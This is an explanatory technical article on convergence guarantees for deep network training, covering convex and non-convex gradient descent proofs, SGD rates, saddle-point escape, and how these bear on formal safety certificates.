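# Convergence guarantees for training deep networks, and what they let a safety certificate claim

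## What does it mean for training to converge, and what does a safety certificate need?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written together as θ. To train the network, someone chooses a measure of error and averages it over a set of examples. This average is the training loss, L(θ), and a computer adjusts θ over many steps to make it small. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the loss (or some other quantity) will be within a stated distance of its target after a given number of steps.

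The strongest theorems of this kind assume that the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Deep networks have non-convex losses, but engineers usually train them successfully anyway, so for many purposes it does no harm that these theorems don't apply. It matters more when someone wants to make a formal claim about the trained model, such as that it has forgotten a person's data or that it will keep a robot out of a forbidden region. If the argument for that claim assumes that training finds the minimum, the argument is only sound if training does find it.

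### Gradient descent and the shape of the loss

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent steps the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Calculating the gradient over a whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random sample of the examples.

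A stationary point is a parameter setting where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, a local maximum if no nearby setting has a higher one, and a saddle point if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A global minimum has the lowest loss the network can reach, L*. The optimality gap, L(θ) − L*, is how far the loss at the current parameters θ is above L*.

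Proofs also need a limit on how fast the gradient changes, because gradient descent computes the gradient at one point and then moves to another. A loss has smoothness constant β if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Classical proofs need a step size below about 2/β.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, x, which the network multiplies by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is abx. Give it a single training example, with input 1 and correct answer 1, and use half the squared error as the loss:

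L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The gradient has components b(ab − 1) and a(ab − 1), so the stationary points are those where ab = 1 or a = b = 0.

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so those points are global minima. They form a curve with two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. The origin, where the loss is ½, is a saddle point. Moving away from it along a = b = t gives a loss of ½(t² − 1)², which falls at first, while moving along a = t, b = −t gives ½(t² + 1)², which rises.

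The loss is not convex. It is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at the origin, which is halfway between them. A convex loss that is zero at two points cannot be above zero anywhere between them.

### Four things that may converge

A training run can converge in at least four senses. The loss may settle at some value, which is what people usually mean when they see a flat loss curve and say the run has converged. The norm of the gradient (its length as a vector) may go to zero. The parameters may settle at a point. Or the model's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, may stop changing. All four happen together when gradient descent uses a small enough step size on a smooth convex loss that has a minimum, but in large networks some can happen without the others.

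Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection with the usual schedule, which starts at a learning rate of 0.1 and cuts it tenfold every 30 epochs (passes through the data). Within each stretch of constant learning rate, the loss levelled off but the gradient norm stayed roughly the same. Too large a step or too short a run might have explained this, so they also tried constant rates down to 0.001 and a run of 300 epochs at 0.01. The gradient norm still did not go to zero, and smaller rates gave larger gradients. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way. On the smaller CIFAR-10 image set, though, the gradient norm could reach zero.

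The loss on a training curve can settle while the slope stays steep. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy function, 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, which has β = 100 and so a step-size threshold of 0.02. With η = 0.01, gradient descent converges to a fixed point. With η = 0.04, it keeps moving among a handful of points forever. The loss keeps changing too, but its average over time is steady, and an ordinary training curve plots this kind of average. Building on this example, they prove only that the average loss stops changing, and they don't establish at what level.

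The gradient norm is also a poor gauge of progress. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the full-data gradient norm fell for a CIFAR-10 classifier and for the language model BERT, hardly fell for GPT-2, and rose on ImageNet, although the GPT-2 and ImageNet runs were still making steady progress. Sometimes the norm rises for reasons that have little to do with the loss landscape. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) studied a 120-million-parameter language model whose gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of its run, and traced the rise to weight decay, a small shrinking of the weights at every step. In layers followed by a normalisation step, weight decay of strength λ pushes the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm towards √(2λ/η), where η is the learning rate, so the ratio climbs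 as the schedule takes η towards zero at the end of training. Scaling the weight decay down along with the learning rate largely removed the rise and gave a lower loss.

The opposite mismatch, a tiny gradient far from any minimum, is easy to construct. In *Training Under Challenge*, Yeganegi, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) analyse a version of the two-weight loss in which the product has three or more weights. With ten weights, each starting at 0.1, the loss is almost exactly ½, as bad as at the saddle, yet each component of the gradient is about one billionth in size. By their bound, the continuous-time version of gradient descent needs more than 12 million units of time (steps multiplied by step size) to double the weights, and the loss curve would look flat throughout.

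Many large runs run out of budget before they converge in any of these senses. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese language model whose loss on held-out text was 2.07 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error) and still falling when the training schedule ended. The gradient norm stayed near 0.10 for most of the run.

Parameters can keep changing after the loss appears to have converged. In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1), (2, ½) and (100, 1/100) all compute the same function, so the weights could move along the curve connecting them without changing the loss. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) presented evidence of this kind of movement in real training, with the weights travelling a long way through flat regions while the loss looked converged. In classifiers, the weights can also keep growing because the usual loss, cross-entropy, approaches zero but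 never reaches it at finite weights. Once every example is classified correctly, larger weights still reduce the loss slightly. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) shows the weight norm on CIFAR-10 growing slowly, roughly as a logarithm, after the training loss is already near zero.

Users of a model see only its outputs, so it may not matter if the weights keep changing. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that some measurements of the learned function can settle into a stable distribution even when the weights do not. But Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers whose overall accuracy was steady while their predictions on individual images varied a great deal. Safety claims are often about individual outputs, and a flat loss curve is weak evidence for such claims.

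### Certificates, before and after training

A certificate is a checkable statement that, under listed assumptions, a training procedure or a trained model has a stated property. *MIBP-Cert* (2024), which deals with tampered training data, splits this statement into a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition limits how far an adversary may alter the data. The postcondition might be that the trained model still classifies a given input correctly. The assumptions also include the starting parameters and the training algorithm, so changing the optimiser can void the certificate.

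A certificate can give a prior guarantee, which is made before training and covers whatever model the procedure produces, or a posterior guarantee, which covers one finished model after someone has checked it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction between "a priori" and "a posteriori" provability. For the prior kind, it requires a proof that some design constraint implies the desired property and a proof that the system meets the constraint. The constraint could be that the parameters are at a global minimum, in which case a convergence theorem has to supply the second proof.

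A posterior guarantee is established on the finished model, so it does not depend on how the model was produced. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026), training is only a heuristic for proposing controllers, and the guarantee comes from a stability test that is independent of the optimiser. *How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017) used a statistical test on the finished classifier to bound its error rates, because training with guaranteed performance was an unsolved problem.

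Some properties can't be certified by checking the finished model alone, because they depend on the training procedure. For example, certifying that a model has "unlearned" someone's data means comparing it with what training would have produced without that data. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that a single deletion method that provably works for every learning algorithm can do no better than retraining, so any useful proof has to refer to the particular algorithm. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) makes the related point that training-time certification in general, including for poisoned data, requires analyzing the entire training process.

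A prior guarantee need not involve convergence either. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) describes a network layer that is monotone at every allowed parameter setting, meaning that its response to a change has a known direction. The property therefore holds at every training step, for any optimiser, loss or dataset.

### From a theorem about training to a claim about safety

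A safety certificate that relies on convergence must establish three things to get from "the optimiser converges" to "the model is safe". Training has to bring the loss close to its minimum (optimisation), the good result has to carry over to new data (generalisation), and the loss has to represent what people want (specification).

In the two-weight network, optimisation succeeds if gradient descent reaches ab = 1. Suppose it does, but the true relation is y = 1.2x and the single training example had a measurement error. The network then fits that example perfectly but is wrong on nearly every new input. This is a failure of generalisation, which more examples would fix. If the labels instead record the wrong quantity, neither more examples nor a better optimiser will help.

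Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the accounting for the first two links. Call the expected loss on fresh data from the same source the population risk. On average, the trained network's population risk exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most

approximation error + 2 × (largest difference between training loss and population risk) + optimality gap

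The approximation error is the shortfall of the best network with the given architecture, and the middle term takes the worst case over all networks in the class. Convergence theory addresses the last term. The middle term needs separate statistical arguments, which are hard to make for modern networks. Bounds that count parameters can become vacuous when parameters far outnumber examples, though bounds based on the size of the weights can do better. Some analyses control all three terms at once for specially structured networks by adding statistical and approximation estimates to the convergence proof.

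That sum takes the loss as given, so it has no term for specification. Occasionally the link between loss and safety holds by construction. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains a network to be a barrier certificate, a function on a system's states that marks a boundary the system cannot cross between its starting states and the unsafe ones. The loss penalises violations of the barrier conditions, so a loss of zero means that the barrier is valid and the system is safe. Few losses are tied to safety in this way. A language model's pretraining loss, for example, scores its predictions of the next piece of text. It does not measure whether the model refuses to help with an attack, which a developer may want it to do. Yeganegi and colleagues therefore distinguish the training objective, the objective under audit and the risk in intended use, and require separate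 evidence for the last.

So convergence theory addresses only the optimisation link, and a given theorem may not establish even that. As Jiao and colleagues note, reaching a stationary point does not by itself control the optimality gap. At the origin of the two-weight landscape, for example, the gradient is zero but the gap is ½. After a run has finished, the training loss can sometimes bound the gap. Squared error and cross-entropy cannot go below zero, so a network with a training loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of a global minimum, regardless of the landscape. This bound is not useful for *Manacá-1B*, whose training loss ended at 2.48, because nobody knows how much of that loss a network of its size could remove. Finding a network of that size with a lower loss B would show that the gap is at least L(θ) − B, but failing to find one would not show that the gap is small. Guaranteeing a small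 gap before the run starts requires a theorem. The simplest assumption that gives such a guarantee is convexity, under which any point with zero gradient is a global minimum.

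## Why do convergence proofs assume convexity?

Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current parameters, while the optimality gap depends on a global minimum that may be far away. If the loss is convex, the slope at any one point limits how low the loss can be everywhere else, including at that minimum. The standard proof applies this limit at each step and adds up the results.

### The proof, line by line

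Write θ* for a parameter setting at a global minimum, so that L(θ*) = L*. Start at θ and move a small fraction t of the way towards θ*. The graph of a convex loss stays on or below the straight line joining the two points, so the loss falls by at least t times the gap L(θ) − L*. Divide by t and let t shrink to zero, and this becomes a statement about the slope at θ:

L(θ) − L* ≤ ∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*)

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the products. This is the tangent inequality, which means that the tangent at θ lies on or below the graph everywhere, including at the distant θ*. If the gradient is zero, the right-hand side is zero and so is the gap, which is why every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum. If the gap is positive, the right-hand side is positive too, so the downhill direction points at least partly towards θ*, and a small enough step brings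 the parameters closer to it.

Smoothness limits how far a step can overshoot. A loss with smoothness constant β cannot rise above its tangent by more than β/2 times the squared distance moved. For a gradient step with η ≤ 1/β, this gives

L(θ_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t) − (η/2)‖∇L(θ_t)‖²

so the loss never increases. This line does not need convexity. Adding the tangent inequality to it gives

L(θ_{t+1}) − L* ≤ ∇L(θ_t)·(θ_t − θ*) − (η/2)‖∇L(θ_t)‖²

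Now substitute θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t) into ‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² and multiply out. The right-hand side above turns out to equal

(‖θ_t − θ*‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖²) / (2η)

A step that leaves a large gap must therefore have moved the parameters a good deal closer to θ*, and this can't go on for long, because the distance was finite to begin with. Summing over T steps, the intermediate distances cancel and the gaps add up to at most ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²/(2η). The last gap is the smallest of the T, so T times the last gap is no more than the sum:

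L(θ_T) − L* ≤ ‖θ_0 − θ*‖² / (2ηT)

For example, suppose training starts at a distance of 10 from a global minimum and takes 100,000 steps with η = 0.01, on a loss with β no larger than 100. The gap is then at most 100/(2 × 0.01 × 100,000) = 0.05. Ten times as many steps would reduce the bound to 0.005.

Weissmann (2026) proves the bound this way in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* and adds that the 1/T rate holds for any constant step size η below 2/β, though the constant factor in the bound gets worse as η approaches 2/β. The one-parameter loss ½βθ² shows why this limit exists, because each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηβ. When η exceeds 2/β, this factor is below −1, so θ changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude.

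The bound includes the distance to θ* but not the number of parameters. Nobody knows that distance before training unless something limits how large the best weights can be. To use this theorem for a guarantee before training, we need justified values for that distance and for β.

### The price of sampling

SGD replaces the exact gradient with a noisy estimate, and the noise adds a term. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, assume that the loss on each single example is convex and smooth. For a small enough constant step size, they prove that the expected gap at the average of the parameters visited is at most

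‖θ_0 − θ*‖²/(ηT) + 2ησ²

where σ² is the variance of the single-example gradients at the minimum. Take the same distance, step size and number of steps as before, with σ² = 1. The bound is 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12, and however long the run continues, it never goes below 0.02. To get rid of this floor, the step size has to shrink as the planned run gets longer. Setting η proportional to 1/√T makes both terms fall as 1/√T, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps, although each step is much cheaper than one over the full dataset.

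If a single parameter setting minimises the loss on every example, σ² is zero and the 1/T rate returns. Overparameterised networks, which have enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, can often meet this condition, but their loss isn't convex.

The bound also applies to the average of all the parameters visited, whereas engineers commonly keep the final ones, which are harder to analyse. For quadratic losses where every example can be fitted exactly, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026) proves a rate of 1/T^(3/4) at step size 1/β.

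### Converging losses and converging parameters

All of these theorems are about the value of the loss. The loss can be close to its minimum even when the parameters are far from where that minimum occurs. At θ = 100, for example, the convex loss ½ × 10⁻⁶ × θ² is only 0.005 above its minimum, which is at θ = 0.

For plain gradient descent on a smooth convex loss that has a minimum, the parameters do converge to a single point. Most of the argument is in the proof above. Since the gap is never negative, the distance to any global minimum never increases, so the parameters stay within a bounded region and must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to some point. The loss at that point is L*, so it is itself a global minimum. The distance to it therefore never increases either, so once the parameters come close to it, they stay close.

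This argument fails for the faster accelerated gradient method, which Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. It adds momentum, taking each gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current parameters in the direction of the last move. On smooth convex losses, its gap is at most 2β‖θ_0 − θ*‖²/(T + 1)². In the example with distance 10, β = 100 and 100,000 steps, this bound is about two millionths, compared with 0.05 for plain gradient descent. But momentum can carry the parameters past a minimum, so their distance from it may increase. For four decades, nobody could rule out that the parameters keep drifting among equally good minima while the loss converges.

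*Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Jang and Ryu, 2025) shows that the method cannot keep returning to two different minima. The proof starts with a continuous-time version of the method and supposes that its path does keep returning to two minima, z₁ and z₂. For each minimum there is an "energy", combining the optimality gap with the position and velocity relative to that minimum, which never increases and so approaches a limit. Subtracting one energy from the other cancels the terms they share. What remains implies that the squared distance to z₁ minus the squared distance to z₂ also approaches a limit. This difference is close to −‖z₁ − z₂‖² when the path is near z₁, and close to +‖z₁ − z₂‖² when it is near z₂. It can only have one limit, so z₁ and z₂ must be the same point. Much the same argument works for the step-by-step algorithm. *The Iterates of Nesterov's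 Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) builds on Ryu's announcement of the continuous-time result and independently proves the step-by-step case, including in infinitely many dimensions.

Jang and Ryu found their proof with OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. About 80% of the model's arguments were wrong, so the mathematicians picked out the promising ideas and asked it to develop them until it produced the final argument. An early version of their paper also claimed partial results for a variant with weaker friction. They withdrew that claim after finding an error in an AI-generated argument that they had checked less carefully than the main proof.

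A proof that the parameters converge to a point may still not limit how far they travel to reach it. *Nesterov Flow May Travel Infinitely Long to Converge to a Minimizer* (Ryu, 2026) constructs a convex loss with two parameters on which the continuous-time accelerated method converges to the only minimum but spirals around it over an infinite distance. An internal OpenAI model supplied all the proofs. Plain gradient descent in continuous time reaches the same minimum in finite time along a path of finite length. So a certificate that depends on where the parameters end up, or how far they move, needs more than a theorem about the loss.

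### Certifying a finished run

The bounds so far are predictions. Convexity also lets someone stop a run at any point and bound the gap from measurements. The dot product in the tangent inequality is at most the product of the two lengths, so

L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖ × ‖θ − θ*‖

For a convex loss, if a global minimum is known to lie within a distance of 10 of the current parameters, a measured gradient norm of 0.001 guarantees that the loss is at most 0.01 above its minimum.

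Strong convexity removes the need to know the distance. A loss is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if it curves upwards at least as much as a bowl of curvature μ, so that for any θ and θ′

L(θ′) ≥ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (μ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

As θ′ varies, the right-hand side traces out a bowl whose lowest value is L(θ) − ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2μ). The loss cannot be lower than this anywhere, and therefore

L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2μ)

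This is the PL inequality, which some non-convex losses satisfy too. Strong convexity also pins down the parameters. Writing out its definition from θ to θ* and from θ* to θ and adding the two gives μ‖θ − θ*‖² ≤ ∇L(θ)·(θ − θ*), from which

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖/μ

If the loss is strongly convex with μ = 0.01 and the gradient norm is 0.001, the loss is at most 0.00005 above its minimum value and the parameters are within 0.1 of the only minimum. These bounds can be calculated after training and hold for any optimiser, step size or length of run, as long as the gradient is that of the full training loss and not an estimate from a sample.

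There is also a better prior guarantee. Garrigos and Gower prove that for η ≤ 1/β, each step of gradient descent multiplies the squared distance to the minimum by at most 1 − ημ. If μ = 0.01 in the earlier example, 100,000 steps reduce the distance from 10 to less than 0.07.

The designer can choose the constant μ instead of estimating it. Adding a penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² to any convex loss makes it strongly convex with constant at least μ. Statisticians do this routinely in ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty. The certificate then applies to the penalised loss, whose minimum is generally at a different θ from the original loss's minimum.

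A duality gap gives a bound without μ or the distance to the minimum. For many convex problems one can write down a second function, the dual, whose value at any allowed point is a lower bound on L*. The current loss minus any dual value is then at least as large as the optimality gap. Take a one-weight ridge regression with loss ½(w − 1)² + ½w². Its dual is −α − α², and the loss minus the dual equals ½(w − 1 − α)² + ½(w + α)², which can't be negative. At w = 0.6 the loss is 0.26, and at α = −0.4 the dual is 0.24. This certifies a gap of at most 0.02 without anyone having found the minimum. (It is 0.25, so the true gap is 0.01.)

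There was no such lower bound for the language model Manacá-1B. Dual lower bounds also exist for non-convex losses, but even the best of them may be well below L*, and then the certified gap stays large even after perfect training.

### Where the proof breaks on a network

The two-weight network, with loss ½(ab − 1)², violates the tangent inequality at its saddle, where the gradient is zero but the gap is ½. The inequality also fails at points where the gradient is not zero, such as (0.1, −0.1), where the gap is about 0.51. The gradient there is (0.101, −0.101), and its dot product with the displacement from the global minimum (1, 1) is about 0.02, but the inequality requires at least 0.51. Gradient descent from this point keeps a = −b and shrinks both weights towards zero, so it converges to the saddle. With η = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the convex formula would bound the gap by 2.02/200, or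 about 0.01, but the actual gap is ½. The curvature along this path is only about 1, so the step size is well within the limit, and the loss falls at every step, as smoothness guarantees, but only from 0.51 to 0.5. This start is exceptional, since a run from almost any nearby point off the line a = −b would eventually escape the saddle, but a theorem that covers every starting point has to cover this one too.

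Adding the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) would make a convex loss strongly convex, but no value of λ makes the two-weight loss convex everywhere. At a point (t, t), the curvature in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other is 1 + λ − t², which is negative for large enough t. Raising λ to 1 removes the saddle at the origin by making the origin the global minimum, where the network outputs zero for every input.

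Deeper and wider networks also have non-convex losses, partly because they compose layers. Squared error is a convex function of the network's output. With a single linear layer, the output is a linear function of the weights, and a convex function of a linear function is convex, so linear regression has a convex loss. A second layer makes the output depend on products of weights. In the two-weight network, the loss is a parabola in either a or b when the other is fixed, but it is not convex in a and b together.

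Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also changes θ but leaves the network's function the same. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so a global minimum with ten different neurons in a layer has that many copies, all with loss L*. If the loss were convex, the average of these copies would also have loss L*. But in the averaged network, every neuron in the layer has the same incoming and outgoing weights, so the layer is equivalent to one neuron with larger outgoing weights. The loss could therefore be convex only if a hidden layer of ten neurons, or ten thousand, could fit the training data no better than a layer with one.

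## What can be proved without convexity?

The convex proof combined two inequalities, one from smoothness and one from convexity. The smoothness inequality alone guarantees that gradient descent reaches parameters where the gradient is small, although the loss there may be high. Most general theorems about non-convex training have this form.

### A small gradient, eventually

For a gradient step from θ to θ′ with any step size η, the smoothness inequality gives the descent lemma:

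L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

The bracket is positive whenever η is below 2/β, so each step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/β, where it is ‖∇L(θ)‖²/(2β). Since the loss can't go below L*, the falls over T steps add up to at most L_0 − L*, where L_0 is the starting loss. The smallest of the T squared gradient norms is no larger than their average, and therefore

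smallest ‖∇L(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2β(L_0 − L*)/T

Suppose β = 100, the loss starts 10 above its minimum, and the target is a gradient norm of 0.01. The bound is 2 × 100 × 10/0.0001 = 20 million steps. Making the target ten times smaller increases the bound by a factor of a hundred.

Like the convex bound, this one does not include the number of parameters. It also doesn't require knowing the distance to a global minimum. If the loss can't be negative, L_0 − L* is at most L_0, so β is the only quantity left to justify.

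The bound applies to the best of the T steps, which need not be the last. As Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019), in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning*, note, one can find that step by calculating the gradient norm every time. SGD makes this harder, because it only ever sees estimates of the gradient. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, get around the problem by stopping at a randomly chosen step. They assume that the estimates are right on average and have variance at most σ². For small constant step sizes, their bound on the expected squared gradient norm at the chosen step is about

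(L_0 − L*)/(ηT) + ηβσ²/2

With σ² = 1 and the other figures as before, a step size of one millionth makes the second term 0.00005. Reducing the first term to the same size takes 200 billion steps, 10,000 times as many as with exact gradients. In general, the number of steps needed to reach a gradient norm of ε is proportional to 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for exact gradients.

This guarantee also applies only to an average over runs. If the expected squared gradient norm is 0.0001, we can conclude only that a single run has at most a 1% chance of a gradient norm above 0.1. For a more reliable result, Ghadimi and Lan do several independent runs and keep the output with the smallest estimated gradient norm.

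### Why a better proof would not help

These rates can't be improved without assuming more about the loss. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that for any algorithm that queries a function one point at a time, there is a smooth function on which the algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to β(L_0 − L*)/ε². This holds even if the algorithm uses randomness and sees every derivative at each point.

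When an algorithm starts from zero, each query to the hard function reveals at most one more parameter worth changing, and the gradient stays above ε until the algorithm has changed about 1/ε² of them. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) extends this argument to SGD by adding noise that hides the next parameter, so each query reveals it with a probability of only about ε²/σ². Finding each parameter takes about σ²/ε² queries, and the total grows to order 1/ε⁴. Under the same assumptions, then, no method can beat SGD by more than a constant factor.

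Extra assumptions can reduce the number of steps needed. If the second derivatives also change at a bounded rate, the best gradient methods need about 1/ε^(7/4) steps. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no deterministic gradient method can improve on 1/ε^(12/7). For sampled gradients, it helps to assume that the gradient on any one sample changes smoothly, at least on average. Methods that evaluate each sample at two points can then reach 1/ε³, which Arjevani and colleagues show is optimal.

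Convexity helps most because the number of gradients needed to optimise is added to the number needed to average out noise, whereas without convexity the two are multiplied. With the figures above, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that means roughly 13,000 sampled gradients with convexity and 100 billion without it.

The hard functions are artificial, and a network's loss may be much easier. But a proof that training is faster has to use some property of the loss beyond smoothness.

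### Avoiding saddle points

A small gradient could mean that the run has reached a saddle point, as happens in the two-weight network whenever training starts with a = −b and the step size is small enough.

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that such starts are exceptional if the saddle is strict, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has a negative eigenvalue there. Near a saddle, each step of size η multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ, so the displacement shrinks if λ is positive and grows if λ is negative. At the origin of the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are 1 along the line a = −b and −1 along a = b, so a run that starts slightly off the line a = −b moves further from it at every step.

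The proof must also rule out a large region further away whose points lead to the bad line. If η is below 1/β, two different points can't land on the same point after one step, because their gradients would have to differ by more than smoothness allows, so each step is reversible. Tracing the steps backwards from a set with zero volume gives another set with zero volume, and combining these sets for every number of steps still gives zero volume. A randomly chosen start therefore has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that are not isolated and to some losses without a single smoothness constant.

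The theorem puts no limit on how long it takes to escape a saddle, though a single saddle rarely causes a long delay. In the two-weight network with η = 0.1, a displacement of 10⁻⁶ from the saddle along a = b grows to 0.1 in about 120 steps. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle adds about 72 steps.

The delays can compound, though. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) construct a smooth function of d parameters on which gradient descent passes d saddles in turn. At each saddle, it comes closer to the next saddle's exceptional set, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor. Starting from a point drawn uniformly from a cube, gradient descent takes time exponential in d to get near any local minimum. In *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, Zuo (2020)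 finds exponential escape times with only two parameters.

Noise solves this problem. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, modify gradient descent so that whenever the gradient is small and there has been no recent perturbation, the algorithm moves the parameters to a random point in a small surrounding ball. It then finds a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change. The number of steps is proportional to

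(βB/ε²) × log⁴(dβB/(ε²δ))

where B bounds the size of the loss and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Apart from the logarithm, this is the same rate as for reaching any stationary point. Take β = 100, B = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. Going from a million parameters to a billion only about doubles the bound. But the logarithmic factor is already above a million at the smaller size, so the theorem is better evidence about how the time scales than about how long a particular run should be.

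In the two-weight network, SGD's own noise isn't enough, however many training examples there are. The gradient for any single example is a multiple of (b, a), which points along the line a = −b whenever the weights are on that line, so sampling never moves them off it. The perturbed SGD that Jin and colleagues analyse in 2019 adds random noise in all directions. It needs about 1/ε⁴ steps if the gradient on each sample is smooth. If it isn't, their bound has an extra factor of d, the number of parameters, which would make the bound too large to be useful for a network with billions of parameters.

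None of these results cover saddles that are not strict. If a third weight is added to the two-weight network, making its output abcx, every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin. The origin then passes both the gradient and curvature tests, even though its loss is ½. The nearly flat starting point of the ten-weight version that Yeganegi and colleagues studied also passes at any practical tolerance, because its most negative curvature is only about −9 × 10⁻⁸.

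### Saddle avoidance in realistic networks

Deep networks usually have no smoothness constant that holds for all parameters, so the proof by Lee and colleagues does not apply to them directly. Without such a constant, a single step can send a whole region of starting points to the same bad point. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a one-parameter loss that equals θ² when |θ| > 2 and 0.5θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 otherwise. With step size η = 0.5, a step from any θ with |θ| > 2 lands on θ − 0.5 × 2θ = 0. Gradient descent then stays there because 0 is a local maximum, where the gradient is zero.

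For almost every step size, gradient descent and SGD on realistic networks provably never collapse a region with positive volume into a set with none. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and softmax-attention layers, any dataset, and activation functions including sigmoid and ReLU, which outputs max(0, x). The proof uses the determinant of I − ηH(θ), where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and H(θ) is the Hessian of the loss at parameters θ. Where this determinant is non-zero, a step is locally reversible. Away from the kinks of the activation functions, the determinant is analytic, meaning it equals its power series near each point. An analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, and this determinant is zero everywhere on such a region only for exceptional step sizes.

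This fills a gap in the saddle-avoidance argument but does not complete it. The argument also requires the saddles themselves to have zero volume, and the proof of this that Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar cite for overparameterised networks covers only smooth activations. Their theorem does not yet cover recurrent networks or the residual connections that transformers use, although they expect the extension to residual connections to be routine. For shallow ReLU networks, *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (2022) proves that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids most saddles.

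Gradient descent can avoid saddles and still not reach a minimum, because it may not converge at all. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (2024) proves that if the step size is too large, gradient descent fails to converge to any stationary point from almost every starting point. In the two-weight network, the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b², which is at least 2 when ab = 1. If the step size η is above 1, a small displacement in the direction of largest curvature grows at each step, so every minimum repels nearby runs.

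### Networks with kinks

ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The loss of a ReLU network therefore has kinks too, and no finite β can limit how fast its gradient changes near them, so the descent lemma fails. For example, gradient descent on the loss |θ| with step size η = 0.1, starting from 0.05, alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. The gradient norm is 1 at every step, even though θ is always only 0.05 from the minimum.

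Theorists define stationary points at kinks using the generalised gradient, which is the set of all weighted averages of the limits of nearby gradients. A point is stationary if this set contains zero. The slopes on either side of the kink in |θ| are −1 and 1, which average to zero, so the minimum counts as stationary.

Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, prove that when SGD trains essentially any popular architecture, every point that the parameters keep returning arbitrarily close to is stationary in this sense, with probability one. The proof compares SGD with a continuous path that always moves along a negative generalised gradient. If the graph of the loss consists of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly, the loss must fall along this path until the path reaches a stationary point. The theorem assumes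 that the parameters stay bounded and that the step sizes shrink slowly enough to have an infinite sum but fast enough for their squares to have a finite one. It covers only the limit of infinite training and doesn't give the number of steps needed to get close to a stationary point.

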